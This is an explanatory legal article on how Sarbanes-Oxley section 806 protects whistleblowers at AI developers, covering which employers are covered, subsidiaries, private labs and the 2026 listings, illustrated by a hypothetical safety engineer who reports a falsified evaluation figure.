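# Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 and the employees of AI companies

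## What section 806 is and how it works

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a United States federal law that forbids companies with publicly registered securities to punish employees who report suspected fraud. Congress passed it in July 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, as part of a much larger Act on corporate accounting and disclosure. It is in the *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title of the U.S. Code, as section 1514A, but it creates a civil claim, not a criminal penalty. An employee who has been fired or otherwise punished for reporting fraud can sue to get back the job and the lost pay.

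Section 806 has applied to large technology companies such as Microsoft for years, but to some younger AI developers only since 2026. It has covered xAI since June, when its parent SpaceX listed its shares, and Anthropic since November, when it listed its own. OpenAI was still private in December.

### Employment at will

In every US state except Montana, courts presume that a job is "at will". The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) explains in *The At-Will Presumption* that an employer may end such a job at any time, for any reason except an illegal one, or for no reason. The employer may also cut pay or benefits without notice. The worker may quit just as freely. California, where many AI companies have their offices, has written the rule into statute. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), either side may end a job of no specified term by giving notice to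 the other.

A contract can change this, but companies usually negotiate individual contracts only with senior people. Everyone else depends on the exception for illegal reasons. It is illegal to dismiss someone for her race or union activity, but not always for reporting wrongdoing. Courts in many states allow a claim when a dismissal violates public policy, and a standard example is dismissal for reporting an employer's fraudulent accounting, but most states accept only policies that appear in their own constitutions and statutes. NCSL counted about seventeen states with a general whistleblower law for private-sector employees, though the count is undated and may well be too low by now. In the remaining states, an employee has to find a narrower statute that covers her case, such as one on workplace safety, pollution or accounting fraud.

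An engineer who is fired for telling her manager that a safety report is false may have no claim unless she can identify a law that made the dismissal illegal. Section 806 is one law that might apply.

### Enron and the 2002 Act

Enron began in 1985 as a pipeline company in Houston and grew into a trader of electricity and other commodities. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002) that Enron used thousands of off-the-books entities to inflate its profits and hide its debts, apparently with the approval or advice of its accountants and lawyers. On November 8, 2001, Enron announced that it had overstated four years of earnings by $586 million and owed $3 billion it had never publicly reported. Its shares, which had traded near $90, fell below $1, and the company filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

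Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been selling it consulting advice. Enron announced a large loss on October 16, and six days later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the markets for shares and bonds, opened an inquiry. The next day, according to a federal indictment, Andersen partners in Houston launched a wholesale destruction of Enron documents and told staff to work overtime on it if necessary.

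A smaller episode led to section 806. In late August 2001 a senior Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, tried to report accounting irregularities to the company's leadership. An Enron official then asked the company's outside lawyers about the risks of firing employees who make such reports. The lawyers replied by e-mail that "Texas law does not currently protect corporate whistleblowers", and added that the state's supreme court had twice declined to create a legal claim for them. The committee called the e-mail shocking but conceded that the lawyers had described the law correctly, which meant that Enron faced little legal risk if it fired Watkins.

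The committee collected other stories from the press. A financial adviser at UBS Paine Webber said he had lost his job for e-mailing clients to sell Enron stock. An Enron risk manager who had warned about the partnerships since 1999 said the company had cut off his access to financial information. Andersen had apparently taken a partner off the Enron account after he voiced doubts. These were allegations, some one-sided, and the committee mostly worded them that way. Its argument did not depend on every one being true. Insiders are often the only firsthand witnesses to a complicated fraud, and Congress had already protected many government employees who report wrongdoing, while employees of public companies had only the laws of whichever state they worked in.

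Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced the bill in March 2002, and the committee approved it unanimously in April. It became Title VIII of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with few changes. President Bush signed the Act on July 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* records that some people already ranked it with the securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, which Congress had passed after the stock market crash of 1929. In *Legislative History of Title VIII of HR 2673*, Leahy (2002) wrote that section 806 sets a national minimum of protection for workers, which states may exceed.

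The committee's case for the bill was entirely about investors, which explains much of what an AI engineer will find awkward in section 806. The section covers fraud, so a product's safety is relevant only where somebody has lied about it in a way that counts as fraud.

### The statute's long sentence

In a hypothetical case, Joan Petrie is a safety engineer at an AI developer. Before each release, her team measures how often the new model helps with requests to plan a cyberattack. The latest model helped in 9 percent of the tests. In the safety report published with the model, the company gives the figure as 2 percent, and Petrie discovers that a colleague deleted the worst test runs from the data beforehand. She writes to her manager that the published figure is false. Three weeks later the company dismisses her, citing poor performance.

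Whether she has a claim depends on one sentence of more than 250 words, which makes up the whole of subsection (a) of the statute. Lawyers read it as a series of separate questions, and she loses if the answer to any one of them goes against her:

- Is her employer among those whom section 806 forbids to retaliate?
- Is she an employee whom it protects?
- Did her report concern one of the listed kinds of violation?
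- Did she make it to one of the listed recipients?
- Did the company punish her, and was the report part of the reason?

Section 806 applies to a company that has registered securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under section 15(d) of the same Act, together with the subsidiaries and affiliates in its consolidated accounts. Such a company is a "covered company". A security is a share, a bond or a similar investment. To register securities, a company files a detailed account of its business, finances and risks with the SEC, and it must then file regular public reports. The SEC writes the rules for those reports and can sue a company for misleading investors. The ban also applies to federally recognized credit rating agencies, and to the officers, employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents of all these businesses. Petrie could therefore name her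 manager in a complaint as well as the company. If she works for a private lab, an AI developer with no registered securities and no duty to file public reports, her complaint will probably fail.

She clearly counts as an employee. The Labor Department's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) defines employees to include former workers, job applicants and anyone whose employment a covered company could affect. Coverage is more open to dispute for people who work for a contractor or outside the United States.

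Petrie should worry about whether section 806 covers the subject of her report. The section lists six kinds of violation: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, and a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The list does not include public safety, or scientific honesty for its own sake. Petrie knows that the 2 percent figure is false, but she must also have believed that publishing it was one of the six violations. That belief is much easier to defend if the company repeated the figure to its investors.

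The statute protects an employee even if she is mistaken, as long as she "reasonably believes" that the conduct she reports is a violation. Leahy wrote that this test was meant to cover all reasonable, good-faith reports of fraud. His statement helps employees, but a court need not give it much weight, because it does not appear in the committee's discussion of the same test in May. Leahy added it to an analysis that went into the Congressional Record in July, the day after the Senate's final vote.

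Petrie wrote to her manager, who is one of the recipients listed in section 806. The others are a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, and anyone at the employer with authority to investigate or stop misconduct. The list does not include newspapers or outside laboratories that evaluate AI models. The employee's act must also be lawful, and Leahy gave the improper public disclosure of trade secrets as an example of what section 806 would not protect. An engineer who posts her employer's confidential test data online may therefore lose protection, even if every word she adds is true. Section 806 also covers people who file, testify in or otherwise assist a legal proceeding about one of the six violations. A report or other act that satisfies these conditions is "protected activity".

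The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment and any other discrimination in the terms of employment. A fact sheet from OSHA, the Labor Department agency that receives the complaints, gives further examples, including blacklisting, cuts in hours and reassignment that harms someone's prospects of promotion. Reassignment could matter in a research company, where a manager can move a safety engineer to a dead-end project without cutting her salary. Petrie has to show that her report was a contributing factor, meaning that it helped to bring about her dismissal, alone or along with other causes.

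The statute entitles an employee who wins to whatever makes her whole: her job with the seniority she would have had, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including her legal costs. The listed remedies do not include a fine, punitive damages, or a reward for exposing the fraud.

Congress has made one large revision to section 806, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* gave employees only 90 days to complain, did not mention subsidiaries, and contained no express right to a jury. The 2010 amendments added that right, doubled the deadline to 180 days, and extended the law to subsidiaries and rating agencies. They also provided that no agreement or condition of employment can waive the rights in section 806, and that an agreement made before the dispute cannot force the employee into arbitration. If Petrie signed an arbitration clause with her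 job offer, as many American employees do, it does not bind her on a section 806 claim.

### The path of a claim

An employee starts a claim by complaining to OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. The complaint can be oral or written, and in any language. OSHA handles these claims because Congress borrowed the procedure from an existing law on aviation workers who report safety problems. OSHA sends the complaint to the SEC and to the employer, which has 20 days to answer. If the facts alleged could support a claim, OSHA investigates, and it should issue findings within 60 days of the complaint. If it finds reasonable cause, it orders a remedy, and an order to reinstate the employee takes effect at once, even if the employer objects. Either side then has 30 days to request a hearing before a Labor Department administrative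 law judge, who hears the evidence anew. The losing side has 14 days to petition the Administrative Review Board (ARB), the department's internal appeals body, which may decline the case. The Secretary of Labor may review the ARB's decision, and a party can appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days of the final order. If 180 days pass after the complaint without a final decision, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, she may instead start over in federal district court, where she can have a jury.

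The two 180-day periods are easy to confuse. Suppose the company told Petrie of her dismissal on March 1. She then has until August 28 to complain to OSHA, regardless of when the safety report was made or when she messaged her manager. If she complains on April 1, she can go to district court at the end of September if there is still no final decision. In a case that both sides contest at every stage, there nearly always won't be one by then. The Code of Federal Regulations allows 60 days for OSHA's findings, 30 for objections, 14 for the petition to the ARB and 120 for the ARB's decision, which adds up to 224 days, not counting the hearing.

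OSHA will investigate only if Petrie alleges facts showing that she engaged in protected activity, that the company knew or suspected it, that the company took action against her, and that the circumstances suggest a link. Her message to the manager shows that the company knew. The three weeks between the message and her dismissal may be enough to suggest the link, since the rules list closeness in time as an example of such circumstances. OSHA will still drop the case if the company produces clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, so her past performance reviews could matter a great deal.

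The Labor Department's in-house process for section 806 claims is under some legal pressure. In 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a $220,000 penalty that the department's whistleblower tribunal had imposed on BNSF Railway in a dispute with a former employee. The court held that the company had a right to a jury, according to Law360's *8th Circ. Vacates DOL Penalty In BNSF Retaliation Row*. In the autumn the Supreme Court heard argument on whether the department's in-house court may impose fines over H-2A visas, which admit seasonal farm workers. Law360's *Justice Asks Gov't To Pick Best 'Poison' In H-2A Fine Case* reports that a government lawyer told the justices it would be highly disruptive to send all such fines to federal court. Neither case arose under section 806, but employers facing section 806 claims have an obvious reason to try the same argument, because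 the department's tribunal can order them to pay money without a jury and only the employee can move the case to a court that has one. The department is still hearing these claims. In January 2026 its Administrative Review Board refused to take up an employee's appeal in a Sarbanes-Oxley case against First Citizens Bank while the case was still before the judge.

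## Which employers are covered

Whatever Petrie reported, she first has to show that section 806 applies to her employer. Coverage depends on how the company has raised money, not on what it makes. A bakery chain with shares on Nasdaq is covered, while a private lab is not, however dangerous its models may be. Under the U.S. Code, a company is covered if it has securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act or has to file reports under section 15(d).

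### Listed shares and public bonds

A company cannot put its shares or bonds on a national exchange, such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, until it has registered them with the SEC. It does so under section 12(b), for a whole class of securities at once. Any company with a US exchange listing is therefore a covered company. (Section 12(g) also requires some unlisted companies with many shareholders to register.)

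Anyone can check whether a company has registered securities, because companies list them at the front of the annual report, which American companies file on Form 10-K. The 2025 *Form 10-K* of Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists two classes of shares and eleven series of notes, which are a kind of bond, all registered under section 12(b) and traded on Nasdaq. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to June, lists twenty-two series of notes. Any one of these registrations would make Alphabet a covered company.

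Section 15(d) applies to companies that sell securities to the public without listing them. A company that offers shares or bonds to the American public must normally file a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933. Once that statement takes effect, section 15(d) requires the company to file much the same reports as a listed one. For example, a data-center operator owned entirely by one investment fund might sell $2 billion of bonds in a registered public offering to pay for chips. It would then be a covered company, and an engineer there who reported fraud could use section 806.

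Unlisted bonds are a less dependable basis for a claim than listed shares. Private companies often sell bonds only to large institutional investors, in sales that need no registration and create no duty under section 15(d). Even when the duty does arise, the law suspends it for most companies in any fiscal year after the first that begins with fewer than 300 recorded holders of the securities. Bonds can easily have fewer, because a few banks and brokers hold them for many customers.

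Some companies keep filing reports after their legal duty to do so has lapsed, because their contract with the bondholders requires it. A company that files only because of a contract is not "required to file reports under section 15(d)", so an employee's section 806 claim may fail even if the company's recent reports are on the SEC's website. Form 10-K has a box near the front for companies with no legal duty to report, and an employee should look at it before relying on the company's bonds to show that section 806 applies.

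### The dispute over subsidiaries

Section 806, as passed in 2002, did not mention subsidiaries, although large corporate groups employ many of their people through them. A typical subsidiary has no registered securities of its own, because its parent owns all its shares. Employers therefore argued that a subsidiary's staff had no protection, because only the parent was covered and it did not employ them.

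Labor Department judges disagreed about when the law covered subsidiaries of listed companies. In January 2004 one judge treated the subsidiaries of the power company Exelon as an integral part of the listed parent. In December another rejected a claim against a subsidiary of the brokerage Raymond James because the employee had not shown that the subsidiary acted as the parent's agent when it punished the employee. Some judges asked whether parent and subsidiary operated as a single enterprise. The Labor Department's *SOX Digest Covered Respondent* describes a case in which the employer was four levels below the listed parent. The employees did not try to add the parent to the case until the day before the hearing, and they lost before the judge.

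The ARB first addressed the problem in *Klopfenstein* (2006), holding that section 806 could cover a subsidiary that acted as the parent's agent in the employment decision itself. This gave employees limited help, because the head office of a large group seldom hears about the dismissal of a branch manager.

Carri Johnson managed the Roseville, Minnesota, fire-safety office of Siemens Building Technologies, an unlisted subsidiary of Siemens AG, a German company that was subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Johnson v. Siemens Building Technologies, Inc* (2011), she alleged that she had reported billing discrepancies and "phantom jobs" that inflated earnings, and that a supervisor had offered to withdraw a poor performance review if she would stop. The company fired her in March 2004, three days after she took her concerns to a team reviewing the branch.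 It said she had failed to meet minimum performance requirements.

A judge heard nine days of evidence in 2006 and then dismissed the case without deciding why Johnson had lost her job. Everyone she had complained to and everyone she blamed for her firing worked for the subsidiary. The judge found no evidence that anyone at Siemens AG had known about her complaints or her firing until after she was fired. The judge read *Klopfenstein* as requiring dismissal of the case against both companies on these facts.

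While Johnson's appeal was before the ARB, Congress amended the statute. Section 929A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which took effect in July 2010, extended the ban to "any subsidiary or affiliate whose financial information is included" in the covered company's consolidated financial statements, which combine the accounts of the whole group. The Senate committee behind the bill said that employers were raising the subsidiary defense in a substantial number of cases and that the amendment would eliminate it.

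The amendment could help Johnson only if it applied to a dismissal six years earlier. The ARB held in March 2011 that it did, because Congress had clarified the old law rather than changing it. The evidence for this was mixed. The word "clarification" appeared in the committee's report but not in section 929A. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, pointed out that Congress had expressly labeled several other sections of the Dodd-Frank Act as clarifications. The ARB replied that those sections dealt with unrelated subjects, and that years of conflicting decisions showed how unclear the old text had been. It added that it would have reached the same result without the amendment.

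The SEC made the best argument for that result. It wrote in a brief to the ARB that if section 806 left out subsidiaries, a whistleblower's protection would depend on whether her workplace was a division or a separate company, though her report would matter equally to investors either way. Excluding subsidiaries would also leave out the people most likely to notice false sales or inventory figures, since they often work in the subsidiaries that make the sales and hold the inventory. Johnson's phantom jobs are a fair example. Siemens and several business groups responded by citing remarks by the law's sponsors, including Senator Paul Sarbanes, who had told the Senate that the Act "applies exclusively to public companies". The ARB took these remarks to distinguish public groups from small private businesses with no outside investors to protect. That reading is reasonable, but the senators do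 not seem to have been thinking about subsidiaries.

Seven years after Johnson's dismissal, the ARB sent her case back for the judge to decide whether the subsidiary had been included in the Siemens accounts when it fired her and, if so, whether it had retaliated.

A federal court took the same view of section 929A the next year in *Leshinsky v. Telvent GIT, S.A.* (Oetken, 2012). Phillip Leshinsky had worked for an unlisted unit of a Nasdaq-listed group. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Dodd-Frank's Extension of SOX Whistleblower Protections*, he said he had lost his job in July 2008 for objecting to fraud in a bid for a public transport contract. Judge Paul Oetken held that the 2010 wording protected him even though his dismissal came earlier. Few if any dismissals from before 2010 can still be in dispute, so the argument over timing is now mostly of historical interest. The ARB's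 test, which is based on the group's accounts on the day of the retaliation, remains useful.

### Alphabet and the other technology giants

A parent company's consolidated accounts must normally include every company in which it holds a majority of the votes. They must also include some companies that the parent controls by other means, such as contracts. Alphabet, which had 190,820 employees at the end of 2025, uses both tests to decide which companies to include.

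Section 806 covers Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, because Alphabet reports its central AI research, including the development of its most advanced models, in the group accounts under "Alphabet-level activities". This applies to a DeepMind researcher in California whichever Alphabet subsidiary issued her contract. Her colleagues in London also have a covered employer, but section 806 may not protect them because they work outside the United States.

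Waymo, the driverless-car company, has no stock listing of its own, but its results are part of Alphabet's group accounts. A Waymo engineer who reports that the company has lied to investors about its crash record can therefore rely on Alphabet's listing. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists Waymo's rides as one of the main sources of revenue for its "Other Bets", businesses outside Google that operate as separate companies, some with their own boards and outside investors. Alphabet still includes the results of a subsidiary with outside investors as long as it keeps control. At the end of June 2026, outsiders held $7.1 billion of interests in subsidiaries that Alphabet consolidated, up from $3.4 billion six months earlier.

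The list of subsidiaries that a company attaches to its annual report can mislead an employee because it may be incomplete. Alphabet's *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026) lists only Google LLC, XXVI Holdings and Alphabet Capital US. Alphabet left out the rest because, even taken together, they would not count as a "significant subsidiary" under SEC rules. Waymo and DeepMind are not on the list, but section 806 covers both. Coverage depends on whether the parent's consolidated financial statements include the subsidiary, so it helps to collect evidence of this early. In *Johnson v. Siemens Building Technologies*, the file contained documents suggesting that Siemens consolidated Johnson's employer, but the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board did not think they settled the point.

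Employees can also gain or lose coverage without changing jobs. Alphabet bought the cloud-security company Wiz for $29.5 billion on March 11, 2026, and has included it in its accounts since then. That made Wiz part of a covered company, although it had never listed its own shares. Staff at GFiber, Alphabet's internet provider, are due to lose the coverage they have through Alphabet. Alphabet has agreed to move GFiber into a new company, keep a 49.99 percent stake and stop consolidating it. In its June report, Alphabet expected to close the deal in late 2026. GFiber's staff will then need another basis for coverage, such as registered bonds or a new owner that is itself a covered company. Employees GFiber punishes before the closing date should still be able to claim, since the ARB asked whether Siemens consolidated the subsidiary at the time of the dismissal.

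A business that is not included in a covered company's accounts may still be liable as that company's agent. In Johnson's case, ARB member E. Cooper Brown wrote separately to argue that there are ways to prove agency beyond those in *Klopfenstein*. For example, a company can be bound because it let others believe that someone had authority to act for it. The majority agreed that the judge had read *Klopfenstein* too narrowly but did not discuss the reasons, so an employee who needs this argument has little precedent to rely on.

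The other large American companies, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, are covered under section 12 because their shares trade on Nasdaq. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), for the year to June, gives a Nasdaq price for its common stock. Subsidiaries included in these companies' accounts are also covered, such as Microsoft's GitHub, which makes software tools for programmers, and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox. Businesses in which they hold only a minority stake generally are not, so OpenAI remains a private lab even though Microsoft is a major shareholder.

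### Foreign companies with US listings

Section 806 makes no exception for foreign companies. The Chinese technology groups Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, have American depositary shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, respectively. An American depositary share is a certificate that represents ordinary shares held by a bank. The companies register these securities under section 12, as an American company would, but file their annual reports on Form 20-F instead of Form 10-K. Tencent, another large Chinese AI developer, is listed in Hong Kong but not on an American exchange, so its employees probably cannot use section 806.

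Chinese law limits foreign ownership in some industries, so companies such as Alibaba and Baidu control part of their business through contracts, without owning the shares. They still include these businesses in their consolidated accounts. The accounting test in section 929A refers to any "subsidiary or affiliate" in the accounts, so it should cover these businesses as well as ordinary subsidiaries.

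Both leading decisions on subsidiaries involved foreign parents. Siemens was German, and HR Reporter's *Dodd-Frank beefs up protection for whistleblowers* identifies Telvent, the parent of Leshinsky's employer, as Spanish. Johnson worked in Minnesota, and an engineer in a California office of Alibaba or Baidu would be in much the same position. An engineer in Hangzhou or Beijing would also work for a covered company, but would face the objection that section 806 does not protect work done abroad.

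### Who counts as an employee

Section 806 protects "an employee" but doesn't define the term. Labor Department regulations define it broadly to include former workers and job applicants. The definition doesn't depend on seniority or occupation, so it covers security engineers and testers of AI models as well as accountants.

Former employees need protection because a company can still harm them after they leave. Suppose that Petrie resigns after reporting the false test results, and her old manager then tells a rival developer that she cannot be trusted with confidential data. The rules still treat her as the company's employee. Applicants can be vulnerable too, because a covered company might reject a candidate for reporting fraud in her last job. In a field with few large employers, that could seriously damage her career.

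The definition is the department's, however, and federal courts do not have to accept it, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes. Former employees have better prospects in court than applicants. In 1997, in a case about a bad reference, the Supreme Court decided that "employees" included former ones in the retaliation section of the main federal law on job discrimination. Applicants have to explain how a company could discriminate against them in the "terms and conditions of employment" when it never employed them.

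Many people who work on a company's AI systems are not on its payroll. Alphabet calls temporary staff, suppliers' employees and self-employed contractors its "extended workforce". Whether section 806 protects these workers depends on how it treats contractors.

### Claims against individual managers

The ban on retaliation also binds a covered company's officers and employees, so Petrie can bring a claim against the manager who dismissed her and against an executive who ordered the dismissal. Leshinsky sued two individuals along with three Telvent companies. To be liable, a manager must have taken part in the retaliation. Running the department where it happened should not be enough, because the law bans discharging, threatening or otherwise punishing the employee.

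Only the company can give Petrie her job back, but a manager could be personally liable for her lost pay and legal costs. His liability may make him more careful about signing the dismissal letter, and it also gives her another source of compensation if the company has run out of money, as Enron had.

An employee has only 180 days to decide whom to name in her OSHA complaint, and federal courts have dismissed claims against managers whom the original complaint did not name. An employee of a subsidiary would be wise to name the publicly traded parent as well. In Johnson v. Siemens Building Technologies, the employee was able to add the parent, Siemens AG, before her hearing because it had already been a party to the OSHA proceedings. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board did not decide whether a parent is liable for a subsidiary's retaliation when nobody at the parent knew about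 it.

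## Private AI companies, and what changes when one lists its shares

If Petrie works for a private lab, a judge will probably dismiss her section 806 claim without asking whether the 2 percent figure was false. The judge first decides whether section 806 covers her employer, and that does not depend on how serious her report is.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2014) describes many claims that ended this way. A World Bank lawyer named Hudes said the bank had fired her for reporting corruption and breaches of securities law to its audit committee and to Congress. In 2011 a federal court in Washington dismissed her section 806 claim because the bank's securities are exempt from both main securities Acts. The bank sells bonds to investors worldwide, who would presumably have wanted to know about her allegations.

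Other employees argued, unsuccessfully, that their employers were public in some looser sense. A charter school employee compared the school's donors to shareholders. An American Medical Association employee cited the association's SEC filings about its retirement plan. Workers at a plumbing firm relied on its government contracts and on the public interest in protecting whistleblowers. The judge in the plumbing case wrote that if a company is not publicly traded, "the Act simply does not apply".

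AI labs resemble these employers in several ways, none of which makes a lab a covered company. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, some labs have defense contracts, and labs commonly send the SEC a short notice, Form D, when they sell shares privately.

The judge's statement in the plumbing case is slightly too broad. A private company may be a consolidated subsidiary of a listed company, or a contractor to one, which raises other questions. The Dodd-Frank Act also separately bans punishing people who report breaches of securities law to the SEC, and that ban is not limited to companies with registered securities. It would not help Petrie, because she reported only to her manager.

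### Section 12(g) and the shareholders who don't count

A company can become a covered company without listing its shares. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, it must register a class of shares if it ends a fiscal year with more than $10 million in assets and the class has at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not "accredited investors". Accredited investors are, roughly, institutions and people with high incomes or more than $1 million in wealth besides their home. The company has 120 days after the fiscal year ends to file.

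Any lab that can afford a few racks of AI chips has more than $10 million in assets. The labs fall outside the SEC registration requirement because of how the law counts shareholders.

Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, including employees with shares. Google told investors in 2004 that this rule had hastened its decision to go public. In 2012 Congress raised the limit and excluded shares that people receive under an employee pay plan, provided the company did not have to register those shares. A lab can now pay 5,000 people partly in shares without adding any holders to the count. An outsider who buys shares from an employee does count, but when labs arrange such sales, the buyers are often a few large funds.

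Pooled investments further reduce the number of holders of record. A holder of record is, roughly, a name on the company's own list of shareholders, and SEC rules count a partnership, trust or company on that list as one holder, however many people have invested in it. Investors often buy into a popular lab through a special purpose vehicle, an entity that exists to hold a single investment.

Suppose 4,000 current and former employees of a lab hold shares from their pay plan, 150 funds and companies hold shares directly, and 40 special purpose vehicles each hold shares for 100 investors. More than 8,000 people and institutions then have money at stake in the lab, but under section 12(g) it has only 190 holders, which are the 150 funds and companies and the 40 vehicles.

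If the company knows, or has reason to know, that people are using such a vehicle mainly to get around the rule, the company must count the investors behind the vehicle. A fired engineer would struggle to prove that, because most vehicles have some ordinary commercial purpose and she is unlikely to have the shareholder list.

Even proof that a lab had passed 2,000 holders and ignored its duty to register might not bring it under section 806. The section covers a company that has securities "registered" under section 12 or is "required" to file reports under section 15(d). The lab would be breaking securities law, but it would still have no registered securities. A sympathetic judge might refuse to let the company benefit from its own breach, but the wording favors the company.

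Foreign companies have a separate exemption from section 12(g), which is how Americans can buy depositary receipts in a company such as Tencent that is not listed on an American exchange. In *Deutschmann v. Fortis Investments* (2006), an employee relied on such receipts. The Labor Department judge rejected the claim because the Belgian-Dutch parent was exempt and had not registered any securities.

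### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Microsoft does not consolidate OpenAI, so section 929A does not protect OpenAI's staff. Microsoft uses the equity method, the usual treatment for a large stake without control. It records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss as an item in its own results and leaves OpenAI's revenue, wages and debts out of its accounts.

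This item probably does not count as an affiliate's "financial information", the phrase in section 929A, though a lawyer could argue that it does. Accountants use the equity method for companies that a group does not consolidate, and Congress was trying to help people who worked inside corporate groups.

The closest ruling is *Mann v. United Space Alliance* (2005). Boeing and Lockheed Martin each owned half of United Space Alliance, and both took part in hiring and dismissing its chief executive. The Labor Department judge still found that none of the three companies was a covered employer in Mann's case. United Space Alliance had no registered securities, its chief executive was responsible for hiring and firing everyone else, and there was no evidence that either owner had affected Mann's job. The decision predates section 929A, so a judge today would first check whether either owner's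 consolidated accounts included the company. Equal joint ventures are often left out of both owners' consolidated accounts, so the result might well be the same.

When a public company invests in a private one, section 806 coverage of the private company's employees depends more on control than on the percentage owned. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, in 2025. Without control, a stake of that size would leave Scale's staff outside section 806, like OpenAI's. Amazon and Google put billions of dollars into Anthropic while it was private, but Anthropic's employees had to wait for its own listing to be covered.

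### The listings of 2026

SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026. *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that SpaceX shares began trading on June 12, after an offering that raised about $75 billion. Section 806 covers xAI's employees because SpaceX's consolidated financial statements include xAI, just as it covers Waymo's employees through Alphabet's statements.

Anthropic listed in its own name. On October 26, it announced that it had filed a registration statement, which was not yet effective (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to the company's notice that the offering had closed (Anthropic, 2026).

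The date that matters for section 806 is November 18, when a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933 took effect. Section 806 mentions a different registration, under section 12, but in an ordinary listing the two take effect at the same time. If the section 12 registration were late, section 15(d) would cover the time in between.

OpenAI is further from listing. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) quotes the company's statement of June 8: "We have not decided on timing yet; it may be a while". OpenAI added that some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. By December 1 it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately. That private sale, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion,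 would not give its employees protection under section 806.

Two smaller labs founded by former OpenAI executives, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, also appear to be private. Anyone can check a company in EDGAR, the SEC's free database of filings. Annual and quarterly reports suggest that the company is covered, subject to the warning about voluntary filers, while a Form D alone suggests that it is not.

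Once a company lists its shares, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires its audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to set up a way for employees to complain anonymously about accounting or auditing. Employees can sell their shares on the market after any initial ban on sales ends. At a private lab, they usually depend on buyouts that the company arranges, and the company may decide who can take part.

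### The date coverage begins

Section 806 coverage depends on whether the company was covered when it punished the employee. The ARB set this test in *McCloskey v. Ameriquest Mortgage* (2008), looking to "when the company takes the allegedly discriminatory action" (quoted in Lechner, Zuckerman and colleagues, *2009 Midwinter Meeting Report*, 2009).

The hard cases arise in the weeks or months between filing and listing. Sonoma College dismissed an employee named Stalcup after it had filed a registration statement that had neither taken effect nor been withdrawn. Stalcup argued that the college was covered because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's general definition of an "issuer" includes a company with a pending registration statement. A Labor Department judge rejected the claim in February 2006, reasoning that section 806 does not use the word "issuer" and that Congress had specified there which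 companies it meant. The judge also thought Congress might have had logical reasons to exclude companies that were only planning to go public.

The result is a little absurd. Once a company has filed, the Act forbids it to make most kinds of personal loan to its chief executive, because the section on loans does use the word "issuer". But the company may still fire an engineer for pointing out a lie in the prospectus, at a time when a lie to investors could be worth most. The decision is still hard to fault as a reading of the Act's words. An OpenAI employee is in an even weaker position, since SEC staff do not treat a confidential draft as a filed registration statement.

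A company can also withdraw its offering before listing. American Capital Access, an insurer of debt securities, filed for a public offering but withdrew after finding private funding. The judge in *Roulett v. American Capital Access* (2004) held that the company had never registered any securities. In any case, it had filed only after dismissing Roulett, and the judge added that section 806 could not apply to a time before the company was covered.

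In *Gallagher v. Granada Entertainment USA* (2005), an employee complained about two decisions. The company refused to promote Gallagher about two weeks before a merger that made it a covered company, and after the merger it decided not to renew his contract. The judge held that section 806 applied only to the second decision.

All of these except *McCloskey* are rulings by individual Labor Department judges, which a federal court need not follow. But they fit the statute's text, and an employee who wanted a different answer would have to persuade a court to add words to it.

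Suppose that Petrie's employer files and lists on the same dates as Anthropic, and that she reports the false figure on October 5.

If the company dismisses her on November 10, she fails the employer test because her dismissal comes eight days too early. This is true even though the registration statement has been public for two weeks and the company is worth a great deal by late November.

If the company dismisses her on December 1, section 806 should cover her. The section forbids a covered company to punish an employee because of a lawful report, and it does not require the company to have been covered on the day of the report. The company will object that her report was not protected when she made it, but wire fraud was already a crime in October, so her report could have concerned one of the six violations even then. *McCloskey* supports her position but does not settle the point.

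A dismissal is harder to judge when the company announces it before the listing but it takes effect afterward. The company tells Petrie on November 12 that her job will end on November 30. In 1980 the Supreme Court held, in a job discrimination case, that the time limit for complaining ran from the day the employer announced its decision, not from the last day of work. By that reasoning, the company acted on November 12, and Petrie probably loses. This gives a company that wants to dismiss a critic a reason to tell her before it lists.

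An employee dismissed before the listing may still have a claim for retaliation that happens after it. If Petrie's old manager calls a rival in January and tells it not to hire her, that is a new act by a company that is now covered, and the Labor Department's rules protect former employees. She could claim for the harm caused by that call, but not for losing her job in November.

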